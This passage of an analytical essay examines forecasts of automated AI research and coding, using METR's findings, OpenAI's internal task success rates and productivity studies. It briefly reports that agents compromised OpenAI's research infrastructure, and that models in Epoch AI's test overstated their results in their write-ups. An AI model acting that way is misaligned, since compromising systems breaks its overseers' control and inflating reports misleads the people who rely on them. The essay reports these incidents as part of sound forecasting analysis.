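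dprkay favours the second explanation, guessing that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. On a chart of AECI, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, amounts to super-exponential growth. But these guesses involve about a dozen noisy scores for the recent period at most, and they can't show whether the latest increase was the last.

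Delays make the timing even harder to interpret. Researchers take time to learn how to use a new model, and dprkay guesses that better pretraining algorithms take three to six months to show up in results. Progress in October 2026 may therefore reflect AI assistance from that spring. If so, the chart does not yet show the effect of the models that staff were using in October.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

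Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts. They translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

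They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The simplest method extrapolates the growth of AI's research taste, their term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. They measure taste in standard deviations among human researchers and assume that AI gains about 3 per year at the 2025 pace of progress. At that pace, an AI that matched the median researcher would take a year to outdo all but about one in 700 researchers, and at twice that pace it would take six months.

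| Method | Further acceleration from AI's help | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | No | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's share of automated research tasks keeps rising on trend | No | Late 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | No | Mid-2028 |
| Each point on the capabilities index raises AI's help by a growing factor | Only through the trend in that factor | July or December 2027 |
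| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 |

The two dates in the first row depend on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the method's settings. In the fourth row, the July date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, and the December date on the assumption that the staff's reports are accurate.

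The full model's date is five to seven months earlier than the first row's, but feedback explains only part of the difference. In the runs that pass the filter, AI usually also starts with better research taste. In the median run, its taste already matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This starting point is generous, given that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

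February 2027 is also the most fragile date in the table. The filter keeps only runs that the forecasters had recently considered very unlikely, and it treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact. Suppose someone starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is this large. They think METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up were this large and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading METR's findings, they should raise their probability to 25%. Someone who also trusts the staff's reports and Anthropic's internal indicator would put it higher, but the low probability the model gave to such a speed-up is still a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

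Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. This moved the predictions later, because most of the runs that had passed the first filter were growing even faster. They looked into why their model had missed the speed-up but reached no strong conclusion. Based on all the methods, they judge that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down.

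### How much acceleration these dates require

The first row of the table is the most useful for judging whether early automation requires super-exponential growth. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder, and the method forecasts it for the second half of 2027 even if the present pace doesn't increase. Feedback moves the date by months in these forecasts. The date depends more on whether the pace has really doubled than on whether it will rise again.

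Under this method, even a return to the old pace would not delay the milestone by many years. The July and September 2027 dates are 10 and 12 months after September 2026. If research taste grew half as fast, those waits would double, and the dates would move to May and September 2028. Someone who expects automation much later than that has to reject another part of the method, such as the starting level of research taste or the assumption that research taste improves in step with benchmark scores.

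ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changes the second of these. The post divides research taste into judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which developers can test quickly, and judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which they often can't. In this version, AI's skill at the hard-to-test kind improves by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, instead of 3. The date when AI outdoes top experts at nearly everything then moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Both figures for the rate of improvement are assumptions, and this one choice moves the forecast by 20 months, much more than the presence or absence of feedback does in the AI Futures Project's table.

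Tadepalli objects instead to extending METR's findings, which cover only AI's effect on AI research, to other kinds of work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. But other kinds of work may depend on data that companies can collect only slowly, and METR's findings provide no evidence against this. The objection doesn't apply to the forecast for AI research itself.

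A forecast that assumes "no further acceleration" may still rely on some feedback, because AI's help may have to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. If that help grows too slowly, progress will slow and the forecast's dates will be too early.

### Signs that the pace is still rising

A third period of AECI scores would be the most direct evidence. At the present pace, Anthropic's best model should gain about 14 or 15 points between October 2026 and April 2027. At 2.5 times the old pace, it would gain about 19. The difference is less than 5 points, about the margin Epoch AI allows on either side of its prediction for a record in January 2027. Six months of scores could reveal a large change but probably not a gradual one. METR also warns that models are approaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, which would hide an increase.

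Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5 and its documentation for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, compared with METR's later 1.9. This increase isn't good evidence of a rising pace, because METR included more unreleased models and its confidence interval contains all three figures.

Labour uplift can grow without progress accelerating. Anthropic's figure of 4 for Mythos in the spring and the staff's figure of 12 in October imply that uplift doubled about every four months. In the example above, it has to double that often just to keep progress steady. To suggest acceleration, uplift would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Outsiders can't measure that difficulty while Anthropic keeps its estimates of algorithmic progress private.

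The cause would become clearer if METR could repeat its study and compare the pace of progress with the dates when staff gained access to each internal model. If progress sped up a few months after each major model, while headcount and computing power for experiments grew as before, AI would be the likely cause. If it sped up after the company hired many people or opened a new data centre, the speed-up would probably last only as long as the company kept expanding at that rate. Running the same study at a company that was never behind its rivals would help to rule out catching up as the cause.

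Rising costs could show that the feedback is approaching a limit. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that AI use by a researcher near the top of the usage range doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day at the prices customers pay. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, use can double only a few more times before it becomes too expensive. After that, AI's help could grow only if models became better or cheaper.

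## Checking the forecast against real programming work

A rising time horizon brings automated programming closer only if AI also gets better at the work programmers do. METR's original tasks come with full instructions, and a computer marks most of the results. Real work is messier. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to speed up a slow program. One step is slow for a good reason that nobody wrote down, and the engineer hasn't decided how fast the program needs to be. Even if the agent's change passes every test, a colleague may reject it because it would be hard to maintain.

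Rejections like this are common. METR found in March 2026 that projects would reject many of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark (*Progress Report*, 2026). *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, addresses this problem by grading each AI-written change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

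On this benchmark, even a leading model fails about half the time to produce a change worth merging. Its success rate on everyday changes is probably higher, because benchmark makers prefer hard tasks. AI can still write most of a project's code when about half its attempts fail, because a programmer can ask for another attempt, but an automated coder would have to notice the bad attempts itself.

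### What a gap does to a forecast

If AI's time horizon on real work stays 30 times shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks, it lags by log₂ 30, or about 4.9, doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI reaches any given length of real task almost 18 months after it reaches that length on METR's tasks.

A constant gap delays automation without changing the growth rate, so a forecaster who finds one has to assume faster growth only if they want to keep the original date.

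A changing gap does affect the growth rate. If D stands for doubling time, then

1 / D_R = 1 / D_M − 1 / D_g

The table starts from METR's figure of about 40 hours in November 2026 and a horizon on real work that is 30 times shorter, or 80 minutes. In every row, METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| What the gap does | Doubling time on real work | Months until month-long real tasks | Months until year-long real tasks |
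|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30 | 3.6 months | 25 | 38 |
| Doubles every year | 5.1 months | 36 | 54 |
| Doubles every six months | 9 months | 63 | 95 |
| Halves every year | 2.8 months | 19 | 29 |

If the gap doubled every year, METR's horizon would have to double every 2.8 months for the horizon on real work to keep doubling every 3.6 months. A forecaster who ignores a widening gap may therefore be assuming a speed-up without realising it. If the gap shrank, the horizon on real work would grow faster than METR's, but only until the gap closed.

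### What OpenAI and Google measured

Naam used Epoch Capabilities Index scores to estimate how long a task various models should manage on METR's scale. He compared these estimates with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. With the models matched on both sides, he found a 33-fold gap for OpenAI and a 41-fold gap for Google.

He also estimated that the best models of 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which works out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

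In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 12 minutes, but an agent can finish some long tasks with help and still fail often on short ones when it works alone. In the six months before the report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

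OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. OpenAI counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Those are probably easier for AI than the rest, so the success rates may be too high for research work as a whole. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, and those may not resemble the work they kept for themselves.

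The company published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The figures count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The first two rows of the table give those success rates. The other rows come from a rough calculation that places each group of tasks near the middle of its range, at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points.

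| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures come from extending the curve far beyond the two points, but the October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 50% figures are more reliable because they lie closer to the data. If OpenAI's staff were using models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which has a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks, the gap at 50% success was about 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, which is 15 months of progress at the recent pace.

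These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An automated coder has to handle both, so its arrival depends more on the slowest-improving kinds of programming than on the average.

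### How much of the gap is real

One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. If the 33-fold gap also rests on an internal horizon of 12 minutes, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours on METR's scale for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 10 hours if the ratio between the two matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and just under 3 hours if it matched Claude Opus 4.6's, a range that includes Naam's estimate. The gap would then be between 14-fold and 50-fold, so a poor conversion to METR's scale could change its size considerably but probably couldn't remove it.

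Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This weakens the 133-fold and 177-fold figures, which compare the best models from any company with work at two particular companies. The objection matters less for the 33-fold and 41-fold figures, because those match the models.

Anthropic may still be further along than Google in automating its own work. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it with people involved. At about the same time, METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision,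 and that some of the ratings come from Claude.

The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a flawed idea work. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. On the curve for October, the impossible tasks would make the 80% horizon about eight times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.7 times shorter. They could therefore explain much of Naam's gap at 80% success, but not much of the gap at 50%.

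METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers, and this difference could explain more. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the company's code, a two-hour task there might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, which could account for most or all of an 18-fold gap.

Even if the whole gap came from this difference, forecasters of an automated coder would still have to include it, because the programmers a company would be replacing know its code.

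### Whether the gap is widening

Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The calculation from OpenAI's success rates also implies slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising by only 30% between March and October. The 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, but that is still longer than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

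The two horizons moved apart because agents improved most on the longer tasks. Their odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. We would expect this from Lifland's argument about general skills, if those skills carry over to longer projects while agents keep failing at some tasks of every length. A change in the tasks could also explain the pattern. OpenAI's staff gave agents a different mix of work in October, and they may have learned which long tasks agents do well. If they instead gave agents harder work of the same length, the success rates understate the progress.

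The summer of 2026 was also an unusual time to measure growth at OpenAI. In July, the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, it restricted the Astra model to more secure research environments, and computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. At METR's recent pace, there would be only about one doubling in the four months from June to October, so losing a few weeks could noticeably lower the measured growth.

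A widening gap is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the evidence for it is strongest at high reliability. A gap there matters much more for an automated coder than for AI writing most lines of code, where people can discard what doesn't work. In October, agents working alone still failed more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, so they could not yet complete most substantial tasks on request.

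### More code, but few more releases

METR used to measure AI's effect on programmers by randomly assigning when they could use it. With models from early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly. By February 2026, METR believed that newer models were speeding developers up, but it could no longer trust the experiment because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time any one task. Much of the newer evidence comes from counting what programmers produce.

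*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of code changes merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes over 28 months. The company reached its goal without undoing a larger share of the changes. But the load on each reviewer also roughly doubled, and automated reviews overtook human ones.

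This suggests that AI can greatly increase the amount of acceptable code. It is weaker evidence that AI completes whole tasks, because engineers with a target for merged changes have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The company also still needed people to decide what to build, so it was some way from having an automated coder.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output further, from lines of code to published software. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, they compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

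| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Proposed changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, which means it is very hard to replace one with more of the other. In the formula that Whitfill and Wu use for labour and computing power, with equal weights, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

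Code output could therefore grow exponentially, or even super-exponentially, while releases hardly change. Releases could also jump if steadily improving AI became good enough to take over reviewing and releasing, because people would no longer limit the pace. Someone who tracked only releases might then mistake the jump for a sudden acceleration in AI's ability.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use. It also dates from May 2026, so it mostly measures the effect of weaker agents than those now available.

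### Rewriting whole programs

A few projects have avoided most of these bottlenecks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude.

GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team one or two years. By that estimate, the project was between 3.4 and 7 times as fast in calendar time and used less human labour.

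These rewrites are strong evidence that AI can write nearly all the code in a large project, and they show that agents can keep making progress on work that would take a person years. But the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can compare the two automatically, so rewrites are the kind of easily checked work on which Greenblatt expects unusually long horizons. An automated coder would also have to build things that nobody has specified so completely. Two successful projects also can't establish a growth rate, which would take a series of similar rewrites and a record of how much human time each one needed.

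### How many colleagues people would give up

The test for an automated coder is a company's choice between its engineers and its AI. OpenAI gave 101 people a milder, hypothetical version of this choice. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

If a team with AI and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without AI, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done (1 / 0.6). That is near Kokotajlo's rough estimate that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026. By the same calculation, his figure of 20 times for an automated coder would correspond to giving up 95% of the team, and the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would correspond to giving up 92%.

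The conversion is rough because working faster is worth more than having extra colleagues, and the respondents' teams do more than programming. People may also answer differently if they actually had to lose those colleagues. Still, the survey comes much closer to measuring progress toward an automated coder than a count of code changes does, and it suggests that OpenAI was not yet near that milestone.

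### Inventing a new method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Full automation of AI research would require this skill. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

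Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. Their results are harder to interpret because the models had already been exposed to the human method. Measuring a growth rate would require a series of methods that were new to every model tested and about equally hard to invent.

The test is evidence against the view that AI could already do research without people, as are the poor evaluations that models designed for METR. It has little bearing on how much code AI can write or how many ordinary programming tasks it can complete. It also doesn't rule out an automated coder, since a company could automate programming while people still chose the research ideas.

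AI may be starting to contribute important research ideas. The people OpenAI interviewed said the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These are individual impressions, but contributions of this kind could accelerate AI research.

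### Trends that would show steady or accelerating automation

The share of code that AI writes is becoming less useful for forecasting. Once it passes 90%, it has little room to grow.

Success rates on real tasks are more informative as odds, because odds don't flatten near the top as percentages do. The table assumes that the odds of success grow by the same factor in the next period as in the last.

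| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value | Next value if growth is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 | 71% in May 2027 |
| OpenAI's agents, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 | 66% in May 2027 |
| Work led by Claude at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 | At least 92% in February 2027 |

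Clearly higher success rates at OpenAI in May would suggest agents were improving faster, provided the tasks were similar. The projection for Anthropic is much less reliable, because a share that starts near zero can rise very quickly when people first delegate work, then more slowly when only the difficult work is left.

OpenAI could track progress toward an automated coder by repeating its headcount question. If the implied output per person grew at a steady exponential rate, the answer would rise from 40% to 70%, then 85% and 92.5%, at equal intervals, because each doubling of output halves the share of the team that people would want to keep. If the intervals became shorter, growth would be faster than exponential. Reaching 95% would take 3.6 doublings from the present answer.

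AI use can grow faster than the work it produces. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. That could mean researchers get four times as much from their agents, or that they run many more agents for a small extra gain. Growth in finished and widely used software would be better evidence, although it could lag behind AI's ability by months.

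Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by giving each new model the same random sample of real tasks, including ones that staff didn't hand over to AI. Experienced employees would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Automation would be accelerating only if each doubling of the horizon on those tasks took less time than the last, whatever happened on METR's benchmark.
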